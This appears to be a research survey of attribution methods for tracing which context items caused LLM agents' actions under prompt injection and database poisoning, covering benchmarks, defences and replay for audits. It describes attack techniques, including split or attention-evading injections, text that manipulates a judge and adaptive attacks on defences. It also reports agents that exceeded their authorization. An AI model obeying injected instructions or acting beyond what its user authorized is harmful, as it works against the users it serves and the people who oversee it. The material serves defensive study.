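Researchers most often test attribution by inserting malicious text into a context and checking whether the method finds it. Precision is the share of returned texts that were planted, and recall is the share of planted texts that the method returned. A second test is whether the scores predict how the output changes when items are removed. ContextCite checks this on removals that were not used to fit the scores. A third test is whether the method recovers known effects in a constructed causal model, such as Mahale's four-step chain.

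### How the standards can disagree

Suppose an experimenter plants an instruction in both the email and the memory note, and the contract agent obeys only the note. In this hypothetical case, the agent makes the harmful call 90% of the time with both texts present, 90% with the email removed and 1% with the note removed. If methods are scored on whether they find the planted texts, one that returns both gets perfect precision and recall, even though removing the email changes nothing. A method that returns only the note correctly predicts the effect of removing each text, but its recall is 50%.

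Agents sometimes ignore planted instructions. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which an agent completed the user's task despite an injected instruction in a tool result. They label the user's request as the cause and the injection as a distractor. An attribution method that returned the injection would have found the planted text but not the cause of the agent's action.

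Leave-one-out can miss most copies of a repeated injection even when it measures the effect of each deletion correctly. If a context contains five copies, for example, deleting any one of them may change little. A method can also predict the effects of interventions correctly and still fail on a constructed model. Redrawing a step with fresh randomness shows what happens when the agent repeats the run from that step, but in Mahale's chain it gives an irrelevant step the same score as the decisive one.

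### Tests with planted text

The team that developed TracLLM and AttnTrace ran the main head-to-head comparisons, using the same tests for both. For prompt injection, Wang and colleagues took 100 long documents from each of three datasets: MuSiQue (questions about Wikipedia paragraphs), NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and QMSum (summaries of meetings). The average document length ranged from 10,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the dataset. They inserted an instruction at five random places in each document, telling the model to give a particular wrong answer, and split each document into 100-word passages.

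In a knowledge corruption attack, an attacker plants false documents in a database that the model searches. The tests used three question sets (NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO) with databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker wrote five false documents for each question, and the model received the 50 texts that the search ranked highest.

Every method had to return five texts. The table shows results from Wang and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset of each kind. Precision and recall are equal on HotpotQA. The times are averages per output, measured on data-centre graphics processors.

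| Method | MuSiQue, precision / recall | Seconds | HotpotQA, precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% / 13% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68% / 55% | 456 | 75% | 146 |
| ContextCite | 72% / 60% | 411 | 74% | 170 |
| Single text contribution | 94% / 77% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| TracLLM | 94% / 77% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| Average attention | 77% / 63% | 2 | 75% | 1 |
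| AT2 | 87% / 71% | 3 | 66% | 2 |
| AttnTrace | 99% / 81% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

Recall on MuSiQue could not reach 100% because each method could return only five passages, and about six were malicious on average. The five inserted instructions produced more than five malicious passages because an instruction that crossed the boundary between two passages made both count as malicious. AttnTrace's recall of 81% is therefore close to the maximum.

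AttnTrace's clearest advantage over TracLLM on injections is speed. The two had nearly equal precision on NarrativeQA and QMSum, and on all three injection datasets with a second model, Qwen2 7B. AttnTrace was also more accurate on false documents, by 7 to 15 percentage points with Llama and 9 to 15 with Qwen.

The Shapley result partly reflects how few random orders the researchers used. They used five for injections and ten for false documents, to keep the running time similar to TracLLM's. With 20 orders, Shapley's precision on MuSiQue rose to 95%, about the same as TracLLM's, but each output took 1,876 seconds. Across the six datasets, Shapley needed two to seven times as long as TracLLM for similar accuracy. ContextCite already had a generous 500 removals instead of its usual 64. Its linear model gives small weights to duplicated texts, which probably contributed to its lower score.

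Single text contribution matched TracLLM on MuSiQue in about a hundredth of the time. The test suits this simpler method because each planted text can usually produce the wrong answer alone. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the number of planted texts and also tested pairs of texts that work only together. In one such pair, the first text gives Bob's favourite phrase and the second is an instruction to answer with that phrase. The table shows recall.

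| Planted texts | Injections: single text / TracLLM | False documents: single text / TracLLM |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84% / 93% | 78% / 92% |
| Three | 84% / 89% | 80% / 88% |
| Five | 79% / 79% | 80% / 83% |
| Two that work only together | 14% / 95% | 36% / 91% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because it comes from a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers compared wording instead of probabilities. The gap is still large enough to matter. AttnTrace did at least as well as TracLLM on the same kinds of pair, with recall of 98% for injections in 21 seconds and 99% for false documents in 9 seconds. TracLLM took 389 and 150 seconds, respectively.

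An investigator relying on a single test should check how the experimenter built the attack, because a tracing method's accuracy can depend on it. RAGOrigin, a tracing method for search-based systems that scores each text independently, matched AttnTrace's precision and recall on MuSiQue in less than half the time. But when the researchers split each injected instruction into four pieces, RAGOrigin's recall on the three injection datasets was 28% to 37%, compared with 77% to 87% for AttnTrace.

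Precision scores also need careful interpretation, because these methods return five texts no matter how many the attacker planted. With one injected instruction, TracLLM's precision was only 24%, but no method returning five texts could have done much better. In an investigation, nobody knows in advance how many texts to return, and four of the five may be harmless.

### Tests by removal

Wang and colleagues also deleted the returned texts and ran the model again. Removing the five texts TracLLM returned reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 96% to 2% on NarrativeQA. The reduction was smaller on MS-MARCO, from 39% to 16%. The model gave the attacker's answer to 9% of the MS-MARCO questions even without an attack, so about 7 percentage points of the attack's effect remained.

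In one AttnTrace experiment, removing the texts that the method returned prevented most attacks, even when it had missed nearly a third of the malicious sentences. Each MuSiQue document contained three copies of an injected instruction. AttnTrace found 93% of the malicious passages when the context was split into 100-word passages, but only 69% of the malicious sentences when it was split into single sentences. Removing the five returned texts lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 1% with passages and to 3% with sentences, so the sentences that AttnTrace missed could seldom produce the wrong answer by themselves.

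Deleting five texts together is a lenient test because harmless texts among the five don't count against the method. The test also doesn't check the individual scores. To check those, researchers would have to delete many different combinations of texts and compare each result with the method's prediction.

Most of these experiments involved answering questions, but one used an agent that works with health records. The attacker placed three poisoned records in the agent's memory, and the agent retrieved 50 records for each query. Across five versions of the attack, AttnTrace found 94% to 100% of the poisoned records. Removing the records AttnTrace returned reduced the attack success rate from 76–93% to 2–7%. This is the closest test to the contract agent's memory note, although the attacker's text was one of many retrieved records and the agent had not written it.

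The results were similar when one model traced another model's output. Llama 3.1 8B analysed answers from closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. When the MuSiQue documents contained three copies of the injected instruction, recall was 87% to 92% for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, compared with 93% when Llama traced its own answers.

### A benchmark of long agent runs

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a benchmark of 1,351 recorded agent runs. The runs come from AgentDojo and two parts of another security benchmark, Agent3Sigma, one of which uses real tools. They include 532 unsafe actions, 410 refusals and 409 actions that served the user's task. Each run is a sequence of up to 97 components, such as a user message, a retrieved memory or a tool call with its result.

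Each run has one label for its primary cause. Some unsafe runs also have an attack chain (the steps that spread the attacker's influence) or an execution chain (the steps that carried out the harm). In one example, several messages establish a pretext, a later user instruction is the primary cause, and a series of tool calls then leads to stolen credentials.

In 62% of the runs that Chen and colleagues scored, at least one other component came between the primary cause and the behaviour. Median distances ranged from one to three components, and the longest was 23. About 24% of the unsafe runs had an attack chain and 40% had an execution chain, so naming a single component would often leave out part of the explanation.

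The researchers tested two simple methods, leave-one-out and incremental attribution. Incremental attribution reveals the run one component at a time and scores each component by how much it raises the log-probability of the behaviour. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first. The last column shows the score for always choosing the component immediately before the behaviour, which can be calculated from the published distances.

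| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Always the previous component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action for the user's task | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% | 36% |
| Refusal | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 37% | 54% | 38% |

Overall, incremental attribution did no better than always choosing the previous component. Leave-one-out did better, but much of its success came from cases where the cause was right next to the behaviour. For unsafe actions, it ranked the cause first in 85% of those cases and in 37% of the others.

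For actions that served the user's task, leave-one-out's score fell to 12% when the cause was further back in the context. This is probably because the agent's own earlier steps repeat the content of the request, so deleting the original changes little. Leave-one-out would then be marked wrong for not matching the label, even though it correctly measured the effect of the deletion.

Leave-one-out was also much better at finding execution chains than attack chains. On average, its three highest-ranked components included about 77% of the steps in an execution chain but only 23% of those in an attack chain. Incremental attribution found 42% of the execution steps and 37% of the attack steps. An investigator needs the attack chain to find the origin of an attack.

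These scores measure agreement with labels, and the labels do not fully meet any of the three standards. A language model wrote the labels after reading the finished runs. Software then checked the order of events, and a language model reviewed the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also report human review, but acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations. Nobody re-ran the agents to confirm the causes, so the labels are open to Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection that a reader of a transcript may mistake something that accompanied the behaviour for its cause.

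### Language models as judges

An investigator can also ask a language model to read the record and identify what caused the behaviour. This takes little compute and doesn't require access to the original model. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this method in the TracLLM experiments by asking a model to cite the texts that supported an output.

The result depended heavily on the model. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B found 17% of the malicious passages and GPT-4o found 60%, compared with 77% for TracLLM. GPT-4o did better with false documents, finding 88% on both NQ and HotpotQA, while TracLLM found 89% on NQ and 80% on HotpotQA. A false statement that matches the wrong answer is easy to recognise as its source, but an injected command may give no evidence for the answer, so a model looking for support can miss it.

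The attacker's text can also manipulate a judge that reads it. When the researchers added to each false document a short request not to cite the passage, GPT-4o's recall fell from 88% to 50% on NQ and from 78% to 37% on MS-MARCO. Current models probably find more of the planted text than GPT-4o did, but they are not necessarily harder to manipulate, so a test of a judge should include text written to mislead it.

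Citing passages is also a narrower task than explaining an agent's run. Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, tests whether a judge can find the agent or step responsible. The judge has to follow a sequence of decisions to do this, and a high score for finding suspicious passages is weak evidence that it can. Agreement with labels that another language model wrote would also be weak evidence, because both models may favour the same plausible explanation.

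### Defence results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking. Researchers use it to measure how often an injected task succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task. Kim and colleagues report that CausalArmor reduced attack success to nearly zero while keeping usefulness and speed close to those of an undefended agent.

The table shows results for the other two defences, averaged over the attack types in each paper. Each arrow goes from the undefended agent's result to the defended agent's result.

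| Defence and model | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% → 0% | 43% → 52% |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15% → 0% | 48% → 48% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-4o | 26% → 0% | 50% → 74% |
| AgentSentry, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% → 0% | 40% → 70% |
| AgentSentry, Qwen3-Max | 33% → 0% | 58% → 80% |

AgentSentry's average utility under attack across the three models was 74.55%. The two papers used different models and attacks, so their figures do not establish that AgentSentry is better than AttriGuard. *AttriGuard* also excludes 62 of 944 attack cases as outside its scope, for example because the user had told the agent to follow whatever a file said. AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent (32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini).

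### Why blocking is not identification

A defence can stop every attack without tracing any of them to a source. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads outside data, does no attribution, but it also had a 0% attack success rate in the AttriGuard tests. With CaMeL, the Gemini agent completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58% when undefended.

In one of AttriGuard's control experiments, a GPT-4.1-mini agent saw only the rewritten tool results, with no comparison between two runs. Attack success was again 0%, although the agent completed 62% of ordinary tasks instead of 71%. Rewriting all the tool results was enough to block the attacks, so AttriGuard's 0% attack success rate is also no evidence that the comparison identified the right cause.

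Suppose a defence for the contract agent flags the directory result along with the email and the note, and rewrites all three. The attack fails, and the benchmark records a success, but an investigator who relied on the same flags would wrongly suspect the directory. High utility is some evidence against such false flags, since a defence that removes too much tends to prevent the agent from finishing its work. But a careful rewrite keeps the facts in a harmless item, so flagging that item may not lower utility at all.

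Zhang and colleagues report that in most runs AgentSentry raised its alarm at or immediately after the first contaminated tool result, and in a smaller group it did so after a short delay. They don't say how many runs fell into each group or how often the alarm came at the wrong point.

The reported false-positive rate is 0% for every defence tested. This rate is supposed to be the share of harmless tasks in which a defence wrongly intervened, but one defence, a tool filter, reduced Qwen3-Max's completion of harmless tasks from 86% to 6%. The filter must have interfered with many of those tasks, so the reported rate can't be measuring wrongful intervention in the ordinary sense.

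Researchers could use AgentDojo to properly test how well a defence identifies the injected tool result, because they know which one contains the injection. They could record every item the defence flags, calculate precision and recall, and include clean runs to count false alarms. CausalArmor would suit this test better than AttriGuard because it flags individual tool results, while AttriGuard rewrites them all together.

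### Attackers who anticipate attribution

An attacker who knows how a defence works can do much better than one who uses a standard injection. In the AttriGuard experiments, an automated attacker knew the method, saw its decisions and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. Against a Gemini agent with MELON, another defence that re-runs the agent, the success rate rose from 0% to 82%. Against the same agent with AttriGuard, it rose from 0% to 6.6% (4 of the 61 cases). Against a Llama agent with AttriGuard, the success rate was 9.8%.

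Allowing 500 attempts did not increase the attack success rate for AttriGuard with Gemini. However, the sample is small, and 4 successes in 61 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 16%. In all the successful attacks, the attacker's aim looked like a reasonable step in the user's task, so the agent still proposed the action after AttriGuard rewrote the tool results.

AttnTrace also ranked the malicious text first every time when Wang and colleagues optimised the texts to attract little attention. The attack still worked on 94% to 98% of 50 questions. Tracing was easy here because there was one malicious text and only ten harmless documents. AttnTrace did less well when the attacker split an instruction into four pieces, but returning ten passages instead of five raised its recall to between 88% and 98%. The split attacks worked only when the researchers left out the user's instruction.

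Simple attacks can defeat some methods. Repeating an instruction five times reduced leave-one-out's recall to between 13% and 18% on the injection datasets. An attacker can exploit whatever a method assumes about the form of an attack, so good performance against fixed attacks is little evidence of how a method will perform against an attacker who adapts.

### Missing comparisons with path-specific methods

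The TracLLM and AttnTrace experiments and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues compare methods that rank texts or steps, and none includes a method that divides an effect by route. AgentSentry calculates what it calls direct and indirect effects, but Zhang and colleagues evaluate it as a defence. Mahale's and Shah's tests have known answers, but they use small constructed models without the attention weights that a method such as AttnTrace needs.

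One missing experiment is a test in which researchers plant an injection and control its route. In some runs of the contract agent, the email could affect the call only through the memory note, and in others only through the plan. Researchers could then apply removal, attention and path-specific methods to the same runs. A ranking method might identify the email in both groups of runs. The test would show whether a path-specific method also identifies the right route, and how many extra model calls it needs.

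Another test would check predictions about individual routes. A path-specific method estimates how much harm would remain if a safeguard replaced the plan or deleted the note. Researchers could make those repairs in new runs and compare the results with the estimates. They could start with the conversations in which Xiao and colleagues separated memory from dialogue, because the effects of repairing each route are already known. It would also be useful to learn whether a ranking of the memory entry and the earlier dialogue that takes little compute would have led to the same choice of repair.

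The AgentSentry results also do not show whether its four re-executions locate a takeover better than leave-one-out does. Running both methods on the same AgentDojo cases, with the same number of model calls, would show which is better. The attack chains labelled by Chen and colleagues could provide more cases, but researchers would first have to re-run the agents to confirm that the labelled steps carried the attack's effect.

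## Why an influential item may still be a permitted one

Suppose the contract agent resists the injection and emails the contract to Alice. If an investigator scored the context items for that call, the directory result would probably rank near the top, because the agent needed it to write Alice's address. That influence was legitimate, because the application's rules let the directory supply addresses. Attribution scores don't measure authorization, which is whether an application's rules permit an item's source to determine a given decision.

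Ahad and colleagues tested how far this can mislead on 24 cases like their bank transfer, in which an action that the user authorizes requires a particular value. In one version of each case the user supplies the value, and in the other a legitimate tool supplies the same value. They scored both versions with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's comparison between the user's influence and that of outside text. Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. At the default threshold, this changed the action from allowed to flagged in 20 cases with one model and 18 with the other.

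Redirecting the action to an unauthorized recipient also made the score more suspicious, but on average by less than the harmless change of source did. A threshold lenient enough to allow every authorized action caught only 25% or 37.5% of the unauthorized ones, depending on the scoring model. AgentWatcher, which applies written rules to the influential text, did better when that text agreed with the user's request, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions.

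### Permission for one decision at a time

An item can have permission to influence one part of a tool call but not another. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. The paper's monitor, PACT, therefore gives each argument of a tool call a role, such as "target" for a recipient or "content" for the text of a message. PACT also tracks which sources contributed to each value and blocks the call if a source is not trusted enough for the argument's role. Similarly, if the user asks the contract agent what is in the inbox, the outside email can supply the wording of the summary but still can't determine who receives the contract.

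An application can state such permissions in advance. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language in which a lookup in a trusted directory supplies the recipient's address, and software checks that the address in the proposed message matches it. The software can't detect the mistake if the policy's author designates the wrong tool as the authority. *ToolFence* (2026) has a language model apply a more general rule, under which a value is authorized if the user asked the agent to get it from a named source and it came from that source. Under this rule, the user could authorize even the outside email as a source by asking the agent to use the address in it.

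Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that trusting a source does not authorize every instruction it contains. For example, a directory's permission to supply Alice's address would not cover a request to copy all contracts to another address, even if someone had added that request to her directory entry.

### A true claim from the wrong source

Suppose an agent sending Alice a contract takes her address from a forwarded note without consulting the directory. The address is correct and the contract reaches her, but the note wasn't permitted to determine the recipient. An agent that takes addresses from forwarded notes will use a false one just as readily, because the text alone doesn't show which notes are accurate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection as a confused-deputy problem, in which a program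 uses one party's authority on behalf of another party who lacks it.

An agent that ignores such notes may refuse legitimate requests. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement may be true, but the agent can't verify it from the email. The paper argues that no fixed policy can block every false claim of this kind without also blocking some true ones. Where a trusted record exists, an application can respond to the note by checking the record, then act on what it finds there. Some approvals leave no record, so the application's owner has to decide whether it is worse to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

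An investigator should also establish an item's real source from the application's own records, not from a label in the text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models adopted wrong answers to arithmetic questions more often when the transcript attributed the answers to a tool than when it attributed them to the user. The effect depended on the claimed source, so anyone who controls the text can produce it.

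### Changing only the stated source

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respect source permissions when they choose an action. They built 450 tasks, writing 250 themselves and adapting the rest from two sets of tool-use tasks. Each task has eight removable pieces of context, called factors, such as the current request, a directory result or an old memory. It also has three decisions to audit: the choice of tool and two argument values.

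The researchers labelled every factor separately for each decision, which gave 10,800 labels. A factor is valid if its source is allowed to determine the decision and it supports the correct choice. It is invalid if its source lacks that permission and it proposes a different choice. Other factors are neutral, except those excluded as too ambiguous. For example, an outdated address for Alice is neutral for the decision to send an email but invalid for the choice of recipient.

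The main experiment added one claim to a context without invalid factors and varied only the label on the claim's source. In one task, the correct action was to exchange an item, and the competing claim was "Cancel Order, not Exchange Items". One version labelled the source as trusted and current, and the other labelled it as untrusted and external. Under the prompt's rules, only current user requests, trusted current records and explicit policies could authorize an action.

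The score in the table is the log-odds of the correct choice, summed over its tokens. Each score is averaged over four models, while the other columns cover five.

| Added claim | Change in score, trusted / untrusted | Wrong choices, trusted / untrusted | Different choices in the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct choice | +0.448 / −0.052 | 5.7% / 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Competes with it | −2.079 / −1.098 | 12.2% / 9.5% | 5.4% |

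For a single-token choice, a fall of 2.079 divides the odds by eight and a fall of 1.098 divides them by three. An untrusted competing claim should have had no effect, but the models discounted it by only about half.

The 5.4% is the share of cases in which changing the label from trusted to untrusted changed the choice. In 4.0% of cases the change corrected a wrong choice, and in 1.2% it made a correct choice wrong. A model that ignored source labels would have a rate of zero, so the error rates are better evidence of unauthorized influence. With no added claim, the models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time, and an untrusted competing claim raised this to 9.5%. When the researchers left the authorization rules out of the prompt, the rate was 14.9%, so stating the rules helped but didn't stop the influence. Results varied widely between models, and the researchers deliberately included conflicts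 in the contexts, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong.

### Removing the valid evidence

A correct action can hide a dependence on unauthorized text. The model may use the directory result while it is available but turn to an outdated address when the lookup is missing. Liao and colleagues tested for this by comparing the model's choices in three contexts:

1. The full context contains all eight factors.
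2. The mixed context lacks one valid factor.
3. The clean context lacks that valid factor and every invalid factor.

Researchers counted cases in which a model chose correctly in the full context, wrongly in the mixed one and correctly in the clean one. In one task, the user had authorized two bags for a flight, while an old preference said four. A small Qwen model chose two in the full context, four in the mixed context, which lacked the user's authorization, and two again in the clean context, which also lacked the old preference. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 3.0%), and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.1% across four models.

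Liao and colleagues do not call this mediation or proof that one factor caused the error. The mixed and clean contexts differ by all the invalid factors, so any one of them, or a combination, could be responsible. The test also doesn't trace an effect through a mediator, because the valid and invalid factors are separate inputs. If a valid factor is removed, the remaining evidence may not determine the right choice, so a correct answer in the clean context may be a guess.

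The 2.4% also does not measure net harm. The small Qwen model's error rate was 27.4% in the mixed context and 27.3% in the clean one, so removing the invalid factors must have introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

### Disagreement over permission

An authorization audit depends on people labelling items consistently. Three outside annotators independently relabelled the factors for 300 of the decisions, giving 2,400 labels each. All three chose the same label 67% of the time, or 85% when labels were grouped only as invalid or not invalid. Agreement scores were 0.61 and 0.63 respectively, where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement. The annotators' consensus matched the researchers' original labels 79% of the time, so one or two of the eight labels for a typical decision differed.

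Labels are likely to be harder to agree on in a real incident than in the study by Liao and colleagues, which excluded tasks with ambiguous goals. An investigator should write down the permission rule for each decision before seeing any attribution scores, have at least two people apply it, and report any items they disagree on.

### Does causing the call make an item an attack?

An item can cause a tool call without being an attack if the user asked the agent to follow the document that contains it. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a document contains an instruction to send a completed report to a given address. That instruction is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is only content to report if the user asked for a summary. The instruction may cause the agent to send the report in either case, so it can have a high attribution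 score in both.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used thousands of emails to compare tasks that did and did not authorize a model to send email. When the user had authorized only reading tasks, such as a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still sent an email about half the time, which was a violation. When the user had asked for replies, it sent one at least 97% of the time, which was correct. Treating every outside instruction as an attack would also make agents much less useful. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that include helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in. Two injection filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced the agent's usefulness to almost nothing.

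The user's delegation still has limits. Chang and colleagues analyse a documented attack in which a user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, and those instructions included a disguised destructive command. The investigator has to check whether the user's request covered the particular step.

A stale record can have unauthorized influence without any attacker. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small Qwen models a current, authoritative record along with an outdated note. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the note when it was plainly old, but always did in the hardest setting, which made the note look newer than the current record. In the tasks by Liao and colleagues, only 500 of the 1,390 invalid labels concerned untrusted instructions. Most of the others concerned outdated memories, records about the wrong person or order,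 and leftovers from earlier actions.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that, across 87 matched comparisons, agents exceeded their authorization more often under benign pressure (23.5%) than under malicious injection (17.6%). A stale record needs to be updated or deleted, while a planted one also requires a search for how the attacker got in. The text may not show which it is, because an attacker can write a note that looks like an old preference, so the investigator has to find out how the note entered memory.

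An injection can also request an action the user already wanted. Suppose the user asks the contract agent to send the contract to Alice, and the outside email tells it to ignore its instructions and do the same thing. If the request and the email are each enough to produce the call, deleting the email changes nothing, although its Shapley value is about half the effect. The call is not a successful attack, because the user wanted it, even though the email contains an injection. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes any deviation that also occurs in a run without the injection.

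The email still matters to an audit. Liao and colleagues would label it neutral because it supports the correct choice, so a list of invalid items would omit it. But such an item can become decisive if the authorized source is missing. In a further experiment with two models, they removed one valid supporting fact, and the models chose wrongly 59% of the time. Restoring the fact reduced errors to 6% when it came from a trusted source and to 8% when it came as an external note with no authority.

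The injection also has to agree with the user's request in every detail. In another example from Chang and colleagues, the user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor, and the injection adds the attacker as a second recipient. Gong and colleagues found that small departures from a correct answer can get past a model that resists cruder attacks. They made three attempts per task against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. At least one attempt succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks when the attacks used a fixed target, and on 36.7% when the target was a nearly correct answer. An investigator should therefore compare every argument of the call with the user's request before treating an injection as harmless.

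## The records and replay that an audit depends on

An investigator can compare the contract agent's tool call with the user's request by reading the log. Finding out why the agent made the call usually means running the agent again, which is possible only if the application saved enough to recreate the original conditions.

### What a transcript leaves open

An auditor can't tell from a single transcript what caused the agent's behaviour and what merely accompanied it, and counting patterns across many transcripts doesn't solve the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a set of 24,000 recorded agent runs for testing safety. They asked which kind of source delivers the injected text that leads to unsafe actions. Responses from online services carried 85% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's designers had also put the attack in a service response in 85% of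 the tasks that the researchers could classify, so the share would have been about the same if the source made no difference. After adjustment for the type of attack and the unsafe behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore can't show whether service responses are more or less effective than local files and memory.

An investigator can easily make the same mistake with a single incident if the agent skipped a check before the harmful call and they blame the omission. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of multi-agent systems in which verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

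One proposal is that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should restore the run at the relevant step, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. Few studies do this. Two language models each reviewed notes on 41 papers about agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

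To restore a run, the investigator has to restore the agent's surroundings as well as its context. Suppose the attacker's email had led the contract agent to overwrite Alice's entry in the directory. If the investigator deletes the email from the history but leaves the altered entry in place, the comparison measures only a controlled direct effect of reading the email, which excludes its influence through the directory. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to go back to a point before the entry changed, or repair both the history and the directory.

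### Copies that match each other but not the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether a restored run continues as the original did. They used 24 states in a simulated tool environment, with a fixed script in place of a language model. Tool calls failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other. They saved each state, made five byte-identical copies, and started each copy with the original run's random seed.

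The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The saved state did not include the position in the random stream. A seed determines a sequence of random numbers, and the original run had already used some of them by the time the researchers saved its state. Suppose the sequence begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.41, and a tool call fails when its number is below 0.05. If the original run used the first number before the save, its next call gets 0.03 and fails. A restored copy starts the sequence again, gets 0.62 and succeeds. All five copies restart the sequence in the same way, so comparing them with one another can't reveal the error.

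When the researchers also saved and restored the stream's position, every copy matched the original run. Rebuilding a state by repeating the recorded steps from the start with the same seed worked in all 24 cases.

The final result of the task did not differ in any condition, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. An investigator who checked only that result would have concluded that the replay was perfect. The test did not include a language model, so it doesn't show how often such differences would change an agent's decisions.

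Restoration can also fail without an error message. In a second environment, AppWorld, the researchers copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using the versions it already held in memory. Only a comparison of the restored contents revealed the problem.

### Replay certificates

A replay certificate is the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run, under a fixed test procedure and with the history unchanged. The reference can be the original run or one rebuilt from its recorded steps. The investigator sets the acceptable rate before measuring.

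How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the effect the investigator wants to estimate. Comparing one particular run with an altered version of itself, using the same random draws, requires exact replay, in which the unaltered copy matches the original at every step. Effects measured as rates over many re-runs don't require this. For example, to estimate how far removing the email lowers the rate of harmful calls, the investigator only needs restored runs to produce harmful calls about as often as the original system would, within a margin chosen in advance.

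Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty when the test is small. If 24 randomly chosen states all matched, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 14%. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at published methods, including Shah's Causal Agent Replay, and found none that reports a certificate of this kind.

Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model. In one test, researchers resent three requests to a hosted model with identical text and the same seed, and none of the four pairs of responses they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. The sample is small, but an investigator who has only a commercial interface should plan to compare how often a behaviour occurs across repeated runs.

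### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. Mahale describes an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different texts. The texts first differed at the 103rd token.

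Replaying a request can produce different text because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, $(10^{20}-10^{20})+1$ gives 1, while $10^{20}+(-10^{20}+1)$ gives 0. The differences inside a model are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which token ranks first, and all later text then follows from a different token.

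Batch-invariant software does the additions for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With it, all 1,000 completions were identical. This works only while the hardware and software stay the same, because a different graphics processor or a new framework version can change the arithmetic.

An investigator without batch-invariant software can still replay the unchanged run many times to measure how much the outcome varies on its own. Mahale advises against reporting any effect smaller than that variation.

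### Coupling two runs

When an investigator removes the email, the model's probabilities for the next token change, so the same random number may select a different token. Coupling means drawing the tokens for both runs together so that they match as often as possible, while each run, taken alone, still follows its own probabilities.

The limit on agreement depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions $p$ and $q$:

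$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|=1-\sum_i\min(p_i,q_i).$$

No method can make the two draws agree with a probability above $1-\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. In an invented example, the contract agent has three possible next tokens:

| What the token begins | Original context | Email removed | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's address | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| The attacker's address | 40% | 40% | 40% |
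| A question to the user | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The smaller values sum to 80%, so the distance is 0.2 and the two runs can agree at most 80% of the time.

The simplest approach is to give both runs the same random number between 0 and 1 and divide that range among the tokens in a fixed order. In the original context, numbers below 0.2 select Alice's address and numbers from 0.2 to 0.6 select the attacker's. With the email removed, the boundaries move to 0.4 and 0.8. The two runs agree only when the number is below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, or above 0.8, which is 60% of the time.

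Maximal coupling reaches the limit. It keeps the recorded token $x$ with probability $\min(1, q_x/p_x)$ and otherwise draws from the tokens that have become more probable. If the original run began a question to the user, the altered run keeps it half the time and otherwise writes Alice's address. If the original run began either address, the altered run keeps it.

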